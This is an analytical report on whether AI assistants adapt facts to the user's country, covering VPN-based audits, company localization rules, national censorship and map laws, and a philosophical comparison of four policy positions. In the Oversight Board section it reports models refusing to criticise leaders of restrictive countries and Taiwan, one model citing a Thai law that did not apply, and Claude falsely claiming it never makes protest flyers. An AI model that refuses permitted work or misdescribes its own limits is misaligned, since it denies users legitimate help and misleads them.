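An auditor who can't travel to Turkey will probably use a VPN, but the VPN's address may not be where the provider says it is. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* compared four large VPN providers in 14 countries. In the main experiment, 48 of 221 addresses failed a location check. A database of internet addresses listed half of these in a different country. The other half responded too slowly to a test signal from a machine in their supposed city.

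Differences between providers remained after the researchers removed those addresses. In Chile, 57.1% of the requests made through ExpressVPN went to servers in Brazil, compared with less than 3% for NordVPN and Surfshark. The choice of provider made a significant difference in eight of the 14 countries. Three of the four providers also used their own systems for looking up web addresses, whatever settings the researchers had chosen.

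The study measured which servers responded, not what the pages said, and the servers usually belonged to the same company whichever VPN provider the researchers used. The choice of provider could therefore have little effect on a chatbot's answers. An IP address in the wrong country is a more serious problem, because an assistant that infers the user's country from it would give a supposed user in Mexico the answer for another country. ExpressVPN and Surfshark had no valid addresses in Mexico.

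An auditor can check each IP address with a database and a timing test, use at least two providers, and repeat the audit on different days. Publishing which network each address belongs to also helps.

### Many small comparisons

Comparing ten countries in pairs gives 45 comparisons, or 540 across four location signals and three assistants. Even if location had no effect, about 27 of the 540 would pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance, and an auditor could mistakenly report them as findings.

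Human checking also becomes expensive, because the judge may make different mistakes in different comparisons and people have to check each comparison separately. Emmenegger and colleagues had this problem when they used Cen and colleagues' data to study whether three models answered differently after a user stated their race or party. They had 72 comparisons with 186 questions each and could afford to have people label only 40 pairs of answers per comparison, which still took about 14,400 ratings.

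They solved this by correcting the judge in each comparison in two steps. They first used the human labels from the other 71 comparisons to learn how the judge's scores usually relate to people's, then adjusted the result with the 40 labels from the comparison itself. The second step matters because applying the judge's average error everywhere would bias the results if the judge made more errors in some comparisons than in others. In a location audit, a judge that is more accurate in English than in Turkish would cause this problem.

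Sharing across comparisons produced narrower intervals than treating each comparison alone, especially when labels were few. Emmenegger and colleagues could not check the intervals' accuracy against a full set of human ratings, so they ran a separate test in which one AI model stood in for the human raters. They also don't report which of the 72 comparisons showed a real difference. They used one answer per prompt from a single day, so their data can't be used to estimate and subtract the disagreement between repeat runs. Cen and colleagues' answers from neighbouring days could provide a rough substitute.

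To prevent false alarms, the auditor has to name a few main comparisons before collecting any answers, or demand much stronger evidence for each of the 540. Narrower intervals don't prevent them. The auditor should also decide in advance how large a difference matters, which Emmenegger and colleagues describe as a value judgement rather than a statistical one. One contradiction about a voting deadline may deserve a public warning, while the same rate of changed emphasis in answers about the history of Cyprus may not.

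## What companies promise and what governments require

If an assistant's answers change with location, an auditor can compare them with the developer's own rules. OpenAI has a written rule on localization, its term for adapting a product to a country. Anthropic, Google and xAI have published rules on political balance but say little about the user's location. All four companies also face national laws, some of which prescribe how to describe a border or a war.

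Company documents are evidence of what a company intends, not of how its assistant behaves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave, as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the models do. OpenAI also admits that training sometimes accidentally teaches a model to break the rules.

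### OpenAI's rule on localization

OpenAI set out its approach in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026). Localization may affect an answer's language or tone, but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". OpenAI promises that if a law forces it to leave something out, ChatGPT will state in each response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It also promises to identify anything it adds.

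Under this rule, users in Athens and Ankara who ask about Cyprus in 1974 should learn about the same events, with the same emphasis.

The rule is less clear for other questions. Read literally, it would stop ChatGPT from giving different drinking ages in different countries, which OpenAI surely doesn't intend. It is also unclear whether using the name "Gulf of America" counts as a change of language, which the rule allows, or of substance, which it forbids. Google varies the name by country, at least on its maps.

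The promise depends on the Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) gives each principle one of five levels of authority. In its consumer products, localization must not override any principle above the lowest level, called "guideline". Objectivity is one level higher, at "user". A user or developer can override it only with an explicit instruction because, OpenAI explains, truthfulness and objectivity should not change in response to hints. An IP address in Moscow is at most a hint, so it shouldn't change the facts in an answer about Ukraine.

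However, the Model Spec makes an exception for localization that "relates to legal compliance". For such cases, OpenAI promises more transparency when it adapts its models significantly, but the Model Spec does not repeat the February statement's commitment to a notice in each response.

The localization rule also doesn't protect the principle that no topic is off limits, because that principle is only a guideline. The Model Spec illustrates the principle with a question about Tiananmen Square, where a good answer describes the 1989 protests and massacre instead of changing the subject. A local version that openly declined to discuss Tiananmen might comply with the localization rule. It would be harder to reconcile with the February promise, since a refusal leaves out all the substance. A version that gave a misleading history would also break the Model Spec's rule against lying, which is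 at the "user" level and covers deliberate omissions that would materially change the user's understanding.

These details come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries list no change to localization or objectivity, although both updates included minor edits. The August update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which should help with questions such as "When did Crimea rejoin Russia?"

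When an answer depends on location, the Model Spec often favours guessing and stating the assumption. If someone asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant another Rochester. The model should ask first when the consequences of a wrong guess would be too serious.

The February promise covers changes that OpenAI makes for a country. It doesn't clearly cover differences that come from a model's training text, such as GPT-5.5's more favourable answers in Chinese about Chinese leaders. The objectivity principle would count against such answers, but users wouldn't get a notice about them because no legal restriction would be involved.

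### Versions built with governments

OpenAI's limits on localization apply only to the products it offers directly to consumers. Its "red-line principles" apply to every deployment, including those with governments. They prohibit uses such as persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation and eroding participation in civic processes.

| Who offers the assistant | Red-line principles | Limits on localization |
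|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, directly to consumers | Required | Required |
| A school or employer with a ChatGPT subscription | Required | Encouraged |
| A developer using OpenAI's models in its own product | Required | Encouraged |

A government chatbot would probably cross a red line if it gave voters a false election date, but it might not if it described a disputed border in the government's preferred terms. The Model Spec lets developers override objectivity and gives the example of instructing the model to argue against affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about such an instruction. Its usage policies still prohibit some kinds of deception, but a ministry building its own service on OpenAI's models would have much more freedom than OpenAI allows itself in ChatGPT.

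The promise may not cover even the pilot that OpenAI names in its February statement, a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, adapted to the local curriculum. The pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which institutions buy for their students, and the Model Spec only encourages the administrators of such subscriptions to follow the limits. Nothing suggests that the Estonian version distorts facts, but students there can't be sure that the consumer promise applies to them.

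National versions raise the same question. When OpenAI (2025) launched its OpenAI for Countries programme, it offered governments a "customized ChatGPT" for their citizens, adapted to each country's language and culture. If OpenAI runs such a service for the public under its own name, the promise should apply. If a ministry runs it, the table's last row probably describes it better.

The best-known case is the United Arab Emirates. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a version of ChatGPT for the country. The report, in the news outlet Semafor, appeared on the same day as OpenAI's localization statement. Its claims come from sources of different kinds:

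- OpenAI officials said that the version was for use by the country's government.
- Unnamed people familiar with the work said that it would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions.
- One unnamed person who had worked on it said that the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

The last claim is about what the customer wanted, not what OpenAI agreed to build, and the details were still under discussion. Albergotti also reported that the global ChatGPT would remain available in the UAE, with notices when Emirati law restricts an answer. An ordinary resident could then be better protected than an official using the government's version.

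Making the special version would involve further training of an existing model. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages, which are hidden instructions, to compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT, but that promise doesn't cover training. The February promise covers localization by any method, but it too is limited to consumer products.

OpenAI itself has said less publicly. Its February statement mentions pilots with "other countries" but doesn't name the UAE, and *Introducing Stargate UAE* is about investment in data centres. In November 2026, Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI on government services, energy, investment and education, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026). The emirate's first pilot for its "AI-native" government deals with food imports. Essaid's *OpenAI deal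 to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (2026) reports that a senior Abu Dhabi official dated the partnership to early 2026. That fits the timing of Albergotti's report but doesn't confirm any political tuning. It is unclear whether the agreement on government services includes the special ChatGPT.

### What other developers say

In its January 2026 constitution, which it uses to train Claude, Anthropic says it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. It asks Claude to be accurate and thorough on sensitive topics, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear. Under this approach, Claude should describe both governments' claims to a disputed island but state plainly that a Romanian court annulled an election.

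Anthropic's constitution has no equivalent of OpenAI's localization rule. Its demands for honesty and accuracy seem to rule out changing facts by country, but Anthropic doesn't spell this out. Its preference for neutral terms doesn't settle most naming questions either, because names such as "Dokdo" and "Takeshima" each favour a claimant. Operators can restrict what Claude discusses, but Claude should still tell users when it can't help, so that they can look elsewhere. Claude need not give a reason, whereas the notice OpenAI promises includes one.

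Google's guidance for the Gemini app also favours a range of views on political subjects that lack a consensus, unless the user asks for a particular one. It doesn't specify whether the balance may change with the user's country. Google has not announced training for even-handedness comparable to Anthropic's, according to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board reviews Meta's content decisions, and this was its first study of language models.

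xAI puts more weight on the user's wishes and says that it aims to "maximize" user control. This could protect a user from an unwanted local slant, but it could also make a model quicker to supply the slant a user seems to want. It doesn't settle what the model should do when it knows the user's country and nothing about their preferences.

The Oversight Board notes that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all tell their users to obey local laws. These terms cover how people use a model, but not what the company will do when a government wants the model to answer differently.

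### Laws on AI content, maps and history

China regulates AI answers directly through its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to improve the accuracy and reliability of what their services generate. It also prohibits content that incites separatism, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. The Measures don't specify what a chatbot must say about Taiwan, but a provider would take a serious risk by letting its chatbot call Taiwan an independent country.

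In February 2024, China's information security standards committee published test requirements that use two banks of questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one bank and no more than 5% of those in the other, which covers subjects such as China's political system, geography and history. A developer therefore can't satisfy the regulators by making the model refuse every question about China, and has to control what it says on these subjects as well as when it refuses.

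The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is based. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 lets the authorities arrange technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking. The Measures exempt organisations that don't serve the mainland public, and they don't require either ChatGPT or DeepSeek to change an answer in Paris. But if a company trains one model for every market, its answers abroad may also follow the domestic rules, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers favoured China in English as well as in Chinese.

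Under India's Criminal Law Amendment Act of 1961, anyone who publishes a map of India that doesn't match those of the Survey of India, the national mapping agency, can go to prison for up to six months. The Survey's maps show all of Jammu, Kashmir and Ladakh as Indian, including areas that Pakistan or China controls. An assistant that draws a map with the line of actual control as the border could cause legal trouble for its operator in India.

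The Act treats words more leniently than maps. It punishes people who question India's frontiers only if they do so in a way likely to harm the country's safety or security. A sentence saying that Pakistan administers part of Kashmir doesn't obviously meet that test, so the map rule is a poor reason to remove the fact from a written answer.

The 1961 Act extends to the whole of India and contains no special provision for foreign publishers. A foreign company's legal risk would depend on whether it publishes in India and has staff or assets there. The government can also block online material under section 69A of the Information Technology Act, on grounds that include India's sovereignty and integrity. Informal pressure may be enough to make a company comply. In December 2022, a minister publicly told WhatsApp to correct a map of India in a promotional video, and the company removed the video.

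Since 2021, Russia's law commemorating the Soviet victory in the Second World War has prohibited publicly equating the aims and actions of the Soviet leadership with those of Nazi Germany, and denying the Soviet people's decisive role in Germany's defeat. Article 354.1 of the Criminal Code separately punishes knowingly spreading false information about Soviet conduct in the war. An assistant could presumably state that Germany and the Soviet Union both invaded Poland in September 1939, but adding that the two invasions were equivalent could break the 2021 ban.

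Neither Russian law mentions foreign chatbots, but companies based abroad are only partly protected. Russian courts have fined Google and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, over material about the war in Ukraine, and regulators can block websites. OpenAI avoids much of the problem by not offering its models in Russia, so users there lose the whole service rather than particular facts.

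The Indian and Russian laws predate widespread use of chatbots, and both refer to publishing or speaking in public. An answer to one person in a private chat may not count as either. Companies may comply anyway, because testing the point in court could be costly.

Governments can also press companies not to distort answers. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, sought comments on a proposed policy statement. According to Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, the statement concerns companies that train models to "surreptitiously" distort answers to factual questions for ideological reasons. Calvert considers the premise speculative. If the commission adopts the policy, disclosure could matter, because a company that tells users a foreign law restricts an answer is not acting surreptitiously.

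### Models that declined to criticise restrictive leaders

Laws can also be associated with a model's behaviour in places where those laws don't apply. In July 2026, the Associated Press reported that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles but not the king of Thailand or China's leader. The story, which ABC News ran as *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), was about the Oversight Board's study.

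The study varied which of ten countries and territories each request was about, but not the user's location. In March 2026, the researchers sent every request in English from one Australian network address, through the developer interfaces of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The researchers tested ten models with seven kinds of request about four leaders or institutions in each place. They sent each request five times and got 13,524 usable responses in total.

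Two kinds of request asked for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. The models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive countries and 14% for the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59% and 16% respectively, Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% and none, and Grok 4 Fast never refused. When asked for an opinion, the models declined 41% of the time for both groups of countries. They refused nearly all requests involving violence.

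Some of the figures for individual models conflict. According to the text, Gemini 3 Flash never refused to write criticism, but a table shows it refusing 25% of such requests about Taiwan. The averages suggest that the report swapped the Gemini and DeepSeek results in one of the two places. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama and Grok are consistent where they can be compared, and swapped labels would not affect the overall rates of 34% and 14%.

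Taiwan doesn't fit the link between refusals and restrictive laws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to criticize Taiwan's leaders and institutions, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places, although Taiwan protects such speech. The model may have been reacting to political sensitivity in general. The study covers only ten places, so it can't separate the effect of a law from other differences between China or Saudi Arabia and Chile. The Oversight Board itself says it can't determine the cause.

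The flyer request also implied a location. It began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably infer that someone would hand out the flyer in Bangkok and risk prison. The Associated Press story mentions a demonstrator in Brisbane who might not get help with a flyer, but nothing in the prompt indicated that the user was in Australia. The limerick is a better test in this respect because it needn't involve a protest. Most models refused it less often than the flyer.

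The study tested flyers and limericks, not factual answers, so it doesn't show that a model would deny an event because a government dislikes the subject. But if a model writes its own notices about legal restrictions, users may read about restrictions that don't apply to them or rules that don't exist. In the study, Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused a flyer, though the request came from Australia. Claude Sonnet 4.5 claimed it couldn't make protest flyers about any country's leaders, but it made one of Donald Trump in all five attempts. To keep its February promise, OpenAI would need to base each notice on a record of what it removed and why.

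## Arguments for and against adapting facts to the user's place

An assistant that tells an Austrian and an American different voting ages isn't changing any facts, and philosophers of language have worked out why.

Words such as "here", "I" and "today" are indexicals, which means that what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. "It's raining here" can be true in Bergen and false in Cairo at the same moment without the two speakers disagreeing, because each is talking about a different city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* starts from David Kaplan's theory, which distinguishes a sentence's character, its fixed meaning in the language, from its content, the claim someone makes with it on a particular occasion. "It's raining here" has the same character in both cities but a different content in each.

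"You can vote at 16" works in much the same way, although no word in it refers to a place. To a reader in Vienna, it normally means that people can vote at 16 in Austria. Philosophers dispute whether such sentences contain an unpronounced word for the missing detail or whether speakers and listeners fill it in. An assistant can ignore that dispute, because the reader learns the same thing about Austria either way. The claim about Austria is still true when the reader is in Boston, but it isn't much use to them.

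Many philosophers test whether a sentence's content depends on context by asking whether one person can assert it and another deny it without contradicting each other. "You can vote at 16" passes, since an assistant can affirm it in Vienna and deny it in Boston. "The court annulled the election" fails, because if an assistant confirms the annulment to a user in Bucharest and denies it to one in Moscow, one of them has a false answer.

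Relativism about truth is a much stronger idea. In its strong form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism*, the same belief can be true in one culture or framework and false in another. MacFarlane (2005), in *Making sense of relative truth*, calls such claims assessment-sensitive, meaning their truth can vary with the person judging them as well as the person making them. Suppose Ann says that pretzels are tasty and Ben denies it. They seem to disagree about a single claim, yet neither seems to be mistaken. A relativist explains this by saying the claim is true by Ann's taste and false by Ben's. Weatherson and Shirreff (2017), in *Relativism*, note that dependence on the context in which a claim is made is uncontroversial in the study of meaning, but the dispute is about dependence on the context in which it is judged.

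Even relativists about taste have little reason to extend their view to court rulings. Max Kölbel, who defends relativism about taste, begins with an argument against it. If A believes something and B believes the opposite, one of them must be mistaken, because what A believes is either true or false. Kölbel replies that, in matters of taste, a belief is a mistake only if it is untrue from the believer's own perspective. But he allows for objective subjects, on which two people who disagree can't both be right, and whether a court issued a ruling is surely one of them.

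A developer who wanted to localise facts could argue that "Crimea is part of Russia" might be short for "Crimea is part of Russia under Russian law", which is true everywhere. Stating it to a user in Moscow would then be as harmless as giving the Austrian voting age in Vienna. But people in Moscow and Kyiv who argue about Crimea aren't just describing two legal codes. Each thinks the other is wrong. Philosophers raise the same objection to treating statements about taste this way, which spares both speakers from error but can't easily explain what they disagree about. If the developer only means "under Russian law", the assistant can include those words and make the sentence accurate for every user. Otherwise, most readers will take it as a claim about which country Crimea belongs to.

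### Four positions

That is enough to answer questions about voting ages and court rulings. Questions about disputed territories and names are harder, and people defend at least four ways of answering them.

An assistant could give the same facts everywhere, as OpenAI promises for its consumer products. An event happened or it didn't, and people who move abroad shouldn't find that the past has changed. Outsiders can also check one answer more easily than 190 national versions of it. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call a related idea uniform neutrality and define it as follows:

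M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

Here M is the model's answer to question x, and K and L are two sets of information about the user, such as two locations. Taken at face value, the formula would count an assistant as biased for giving the correct voting age in both Vienna and Boston. Naming the place in the question fixes this. Let x_p be the question with place p written into it, such as "How old do you have to be to vote in Austria?" A good assistant should then meet two conditions:

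M(x_p | K) ≈ M(x_p | L), for every place p

M(x | K) ≈ M(x_K | K)

Under the first, users in Vienna and Boston get the same answer about Austria. Under the second, a user in Vienna who doesn't name a country gets the answer for Austria. A question about Romania's Constitutional Court already names the country, so the user's location shouldn't change the answer.

Alternatively, the assistant could use the local official view by default. Google does this with names on its maps, and India's map law requires it for borders. The best argument for this approach is that if a company has to pick a default, an elected government has a better claim to set it than a product team in California. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the assistants that the rest of the world uses, and nobody in Delhi or Nairobi elected them. People also need the official version for practical reasons.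 For example, someone in Delhi preparing a map for publication needs the borders that the Survey of India uses, whether or not they agree with those borders.

Another approach is to present all the main claims to everyone and say who holds each one. Anthropic asks Claude to do something close to this on questions without a consensus, and Google Maps shows users outside the United States and Mexico both "Gulf of Mexico" and "Gulf of America". Fisher and colleagues call this approach reasonable pluralism, after the philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people in a free society will always have conflicting views. Saying who holds a disputed claim turns it into a statement both sides can accept. For example, a Ukrainian diplomat would agree that Moscow considers Crimea Russian.

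Lastly, a company could obey local legal limits but disclose them, as OpenAI promises to do in ChatGPT. Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010 that told users when it had removed results. The argument for this approach is that a law may force a company to choose between giving an incomplete answer and giving none, and users who know that something is missing can look for it elsewhere.

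Only the policy of giving the local official view conflicts with the others. Giving the same facts everywhere rules out variation but doesn't specify what the answer should contain, so an assistant that gave Washington's view of every dispute to the whole world would comply. Presenting all the main claims does specify this. Disclosed legal limits are an exception for cases where the law compels a company, and a company could add that exception to any general rule.

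### Whose outlook a single answer carries

A single worldwide answer may reflect the outlook of the model's makers. Earlier tests offer some support for this concern, because models often default to US rules when a question names no country, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers favoured China in both English and Chinese.

Fisher and colleagues go further and argue that full political neutrality is impossible. A moderate view is itself a political position, and taking no position tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance, that not everyone shares. Training text and human raters also carry biases, and a model that is balanced on average can still give a slanted answer because its output is partly random.

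This is a good argument about viewpoints, but it doesn't apply to facts. An assistant can correctly say that the Romanian court annulled the election, even though no answer about whether the court was right to do so will seem neutral to everyone.

It also doesn't support a separate answer for each country. If a worldwide account of Cyprus in 1974 leaves out the Greek-backed coup, the remedy is to add the coup for everyone. Better sourcing takes some care. Li and colleagues found that Russian outlets vastly outnumbered Ukrainian ones in their set of English articles about Crimea. But defaulting to the local government's position replaces the developer's outlook with that government's, and the user may share neither. For example, someone in Moscow who opposes the war would get the Russian government's account because of their IP address.

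Fisher and colleagues also keep neutrality as a goal. They take the idea that neutrality comes in degrees from the philosopher Joseph Raz, and propose eight ways to approximate it. The table applies these approaches to a question about Crimea's status.

| Approximation | What would happen | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | The user gets no facts |
| Avoidance | It describes the peninsula's geography instead | The user may be confused, and the chosen detail can still suggest a side |
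| Reasonable pluralism | It presents Kyiv's and Moscow's claims | Long answers, and weak claims can look as credible as strong ones |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as partial | A labelled slant can still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers all users alike | It ignores individual needs, and the shared answer may be slanted |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own view | It reinforces what the user already believes |
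| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known slants | The slants remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Rival assistants take different views | Users have to compare contradictory answers |

Reflective neutrality looks like the local official view, but it follows the individual's politics, and a location is poor evidence of those.

Fisher and colleagues also checked which approximations models from 2024 and early 2025 already used. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 69% of the time, so those models could already present the main claims. The risk is that a model does this where it shouldn't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 69% of the questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration, which the researchers thought deserved a direct answer. That figure is uncertain because GPT-4o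 assigned the labels, and of the two people who checked 15 of them, one agreed with only 60% and the other with 40%. Still, a model with this habit might also treat a plain fact, such as whether a court issued a ruling, as disputed.

Users may like slanted answers. Fisher and colleagues cite three studies to support the claim that people prefer models that reinforce their own views, which gives companies a commercial reason to adapt answers. But this evidence is about agreeing with individuals, and it doesn't show that people want their government's version of events. People can also like an answer because they don't know what it left out. A more useful survey would show people two countries' versions of an answer and ask which they would have wanted, and whether they would want to know that the other existed.

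### Shared facts and wrong guesses

Suppose two friends, one in Athens and one in Izmir, ask the same assistant what happened in Cyprus in July 1974 and then argue about it. The assistant tells the friend in Athens about the Turkish landing but not the coup five days earlier. It tells the friend in Izmir about the coup but only vaguely describes the landing. Each will think the other is ignorant or dishonest. If the assistant tells them both about both events, they can discuss their real disagreement, which is what the coup justified.

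Differences between an assistant's answers are harder to notice than differences between national newspapers or schoolbooks, which have always existed and still leave people able to argue across borders. Anyone can pick up a foreign newspaper, but an assistant's other answer appears only to someone who seems to be elsewhere, and most people would assume that the same product gives everyone the same history. Giving the same facts to two friends who disagree about Cyprus won't make them agree, but it lets each of them check what the other claims.

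Assistants can also guess the location wrong because of a VPN, a roaming phone or an old saved address, and the harm depends on the question. If an assistant wrongly places a user in Austria and answers "In Austria, you can vote at 16", the user will probably notice the mistake. If it uses the same wrong guess to pick a side in a territorial dispute, the answer may not show that it guessed at all.

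A default of giving the local official view is hardest to apply to people in disputed places. Someone in Crimea, for example, probably connects through a Russian network. To give them the local official view, the assistant must first decide which country they are in, which is the question in dispute. If it relies on the network address, it decides in favour of whoever runs the network.

### Legal limits, withdrawal and danger

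A company that refuses to comply with a censorship law may have to leave the country. Users there would lose its help with medicine, tax and homework as well as politics, and would turn to domestic assistants that follow the same law, perhaps without telling users. An assistant that openly declined to discuss a few subjects could leave them better informed than no assistant.

How convincing this is depends on what the law demands. If the company omits a fact but includes a notice, users know that something is missing. A compulsory false statement is worse, though the company could still attribute it, for instance by writing that local law requires the service to describe the territory in a certain way. If the government bans the notice too, the company must either mislead its users or leave the country. Complying also does longer-term harm, since each government that wins a restriction shows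 others that the company will give way.

Some answers may put the user in danger. In Thailand, a person who publishes criticism of the king can go to prison, so copying a frank answer into a post could seriously harm the user. This danger is a reason to warn the user, but it doesn't require changing the account of events. Whether publishing something is legal depends on the place, so the assistant can give everyone the same facts and add the local law when the user plans to publish. Refusing to answer can also be harmful, and Fisher and colleagues give the example of a refusal that keeps members of a minority from learning their rights.

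A warning may frighten someone the assistant wrongly thinks is in Bangkok, and it won't help if the police can read the chat history. The question may then be as incriminating as the answer, and a local version of the facts wouldn't help either.

### Misleading without a false sentence

An assistant can satisfy a ban on false statements and still tell two users different stories. Compare these sentences about Romania:

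> The court annulled the election after intelligence services reported a coordinated online campaign for a far-right candidate.

> The court annulled the election two days before the run-off, after an outsider had unexpectedly come first.

Both statements are true, but a reader who saw only the first might conclude that the court had rescued the election, while one who saw only the second might suspect that the court had stolen it. Similarly, Fisher and colleagues argue that if someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, replying with only the current share can look like an endorsement of it.

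This is why OpenAI's rule covers the balance of facts as well as their substance. A developer could list the points that every answer to a sensitive question must include, then check that users everywhere get them. Answers can still add local detail. A French voter who asks about foreign interference may reasonably want more about France than a reader in Chile does, and the answer can provide it as long as it doesn't leave out anything the Chilean answer includes.

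### Four questions, each for two users

The table shows what each position implies for four questions.

| Position | Voting age | Name of the gulf | Status of Crimea | Romania's 2024 election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts everywhere | The user's own country's rule | One wording for all | One account for all | Annulled |
| Local official view | The user's own country's rule | The local official name | Russian in Moscow, Ukrainian in Kyiv | Annulled, unless the user's government denies it |
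| All main claims | The user's own country's rule | Both names, with who uses them | Both claims, with who recognises them | Annulled, with the dispute over whether it was right |
| Disclosed legal limits | The user's own country's rule | Changes only if a law restricts names | May omit a claim, with a notice | Changes only if a law restricts the subject |

**How old do I have to be to vote?** All four positions give the same result here. A good answer for a user in Vienna would be:

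> In Austria, you can vote from age 16, but only Austrian citizens can vote in national elections. If you vote in another country, which one is it?

And for a user in Boston:

> In the United States, you must be a citizen and at least 18 on election day. Some states let 17-year-olds vote in primaries if they will be 18 by the general election. If you vote in another country, which one is it?

The last sentence of each is there because voting depends on citizenship, and the assistant probably knows only where the user is.

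**What is the gulf between Mexico and Florida called?** Giving the local official view is most defensible here, because a name contains little that could be false. Mexico objected to Google's rule of using each country's official name, but Fortune reported that Cris Turner, a Google vice president, wrote to Mexico's government that the company would not change it.

A rule based on official names still requires someone to decide which countries' names count. Google listed only the United States and Mexico as places where users see a single name for the gulf, although Cuba also has a coast on it and officially calls it the Gulf of Mexico in Spanish.

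An assistant has room for a sentence, so it can tell both users everything. For someone in Houston:

> The US government switched from "Gulf of Mexico" to "Gulf of America" in 2025. Mexico and most other countries still use "Gulf of Mexico".

For someone in Veracruz:

Mexico and most other countries use the name "Gulf of Mexico". The US government did too until 2025, when it switched to "Gulf of America".

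Only the order of the names differs, and each user first sees the one they are most likely to need. When the gulf comes up in passing, as in a question about a hurricane, the assistant can use whichever name the user did. If the user didn't name it, the assistant can mention both names once and then write "the gulf".

**Who controls Crimea, and who recognises the claim?** Under the local official view, users in Moscow and Kyiv would get opposite accounts of the peninsula's status, and neither would learn how other governments see it. One answer can serve both:

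> Russia controls Crimea, which it seized from Ukraine and annexed in 2014. Ukraine considers Crimea its own territory under occupation, and most governments agree. Russia considers it Russian and cites a March 2014 referendum, which the UN General Assembly declared invalid. A few governments, including Nicaragua's, accept Russia's claim. This is the position as of December 2026.

The date is there because "controls" is in the present tense, so the claim depends on when someone makes it, much as the meaning of "here" depends on where someone says it. Russia and Ukraine resumed US-mediated talks on 10 November 2026 after a nine-month gap, according to Daily Sabah's *Russia, Ukraine resume US-mediated peace talks after 9 months* (2026). A settlement could change the answer, but it would do so for users in both cities.

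An assistant that names who holds each claim also has to be careful with numbers. In the latest vote in the UN's records, in December 2025, the General Assembly passed *Situation of human rights in the temporarily occupied territories of Ukraine* (2025) by 79 votes to 16, with 73 abstentions. The resolution reaffirmed that the Assembly does not recognise Russia's annexation of Crimea. An assistant could mislead people by reporting that only 79 countries reject Russia's claim, because the resolution was mainly about human rights and a government that abstains hasn't recognised the annexation. The fall from 100 votes in 2014 also doesn't show that 21 countries changed their minds about who owns Crimea, because the two resolutions differ.

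The *EU Statement* from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, calls Russia's annexation of Crimea illegal and Crimea Ukrainian. This is firmer than a neutral summary would be. An assistant should report it as the EU's position to users in both Moscow and Warsaw, rather than adopt the wording as its own only in Warsaw.

Russia punishes public calls to separate territory from the country, and Ukraine punishes public justification of Russia's aggression, so a user in either country who plans to post about Crimea may need a warning about local law.

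**Was Romania's 2024 presidential election annulled?** A user in Bucharest and a user in Moscow should get the same answer:

> Yes. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December 2024, after the first round and two days before the planned run-off, and ordered a completely new election. It cited manipulation of the campaign, including on social media. Supporters of Călin Georgescu, the far-right candidate who had come first, protested against the decision. Romanians voted again in May 2025 and elected Nicușor Dan.

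Whether the court was right is a separate question, and the assistant should give both users the main arguments. It should also be careful with authorities that seem to settle the question. In January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published a report on when courts may cancel elections. Marica explains in *Venice Commission clarifies conditions for constitutional courts to cancel elections* that the report refers to the Romanian case but doesn't assess the court's decision. An assistant would therefore be wrong to cite the report as approval of the annulment to a user in Bucharest, or as condemnation of it to a user in Moscow.
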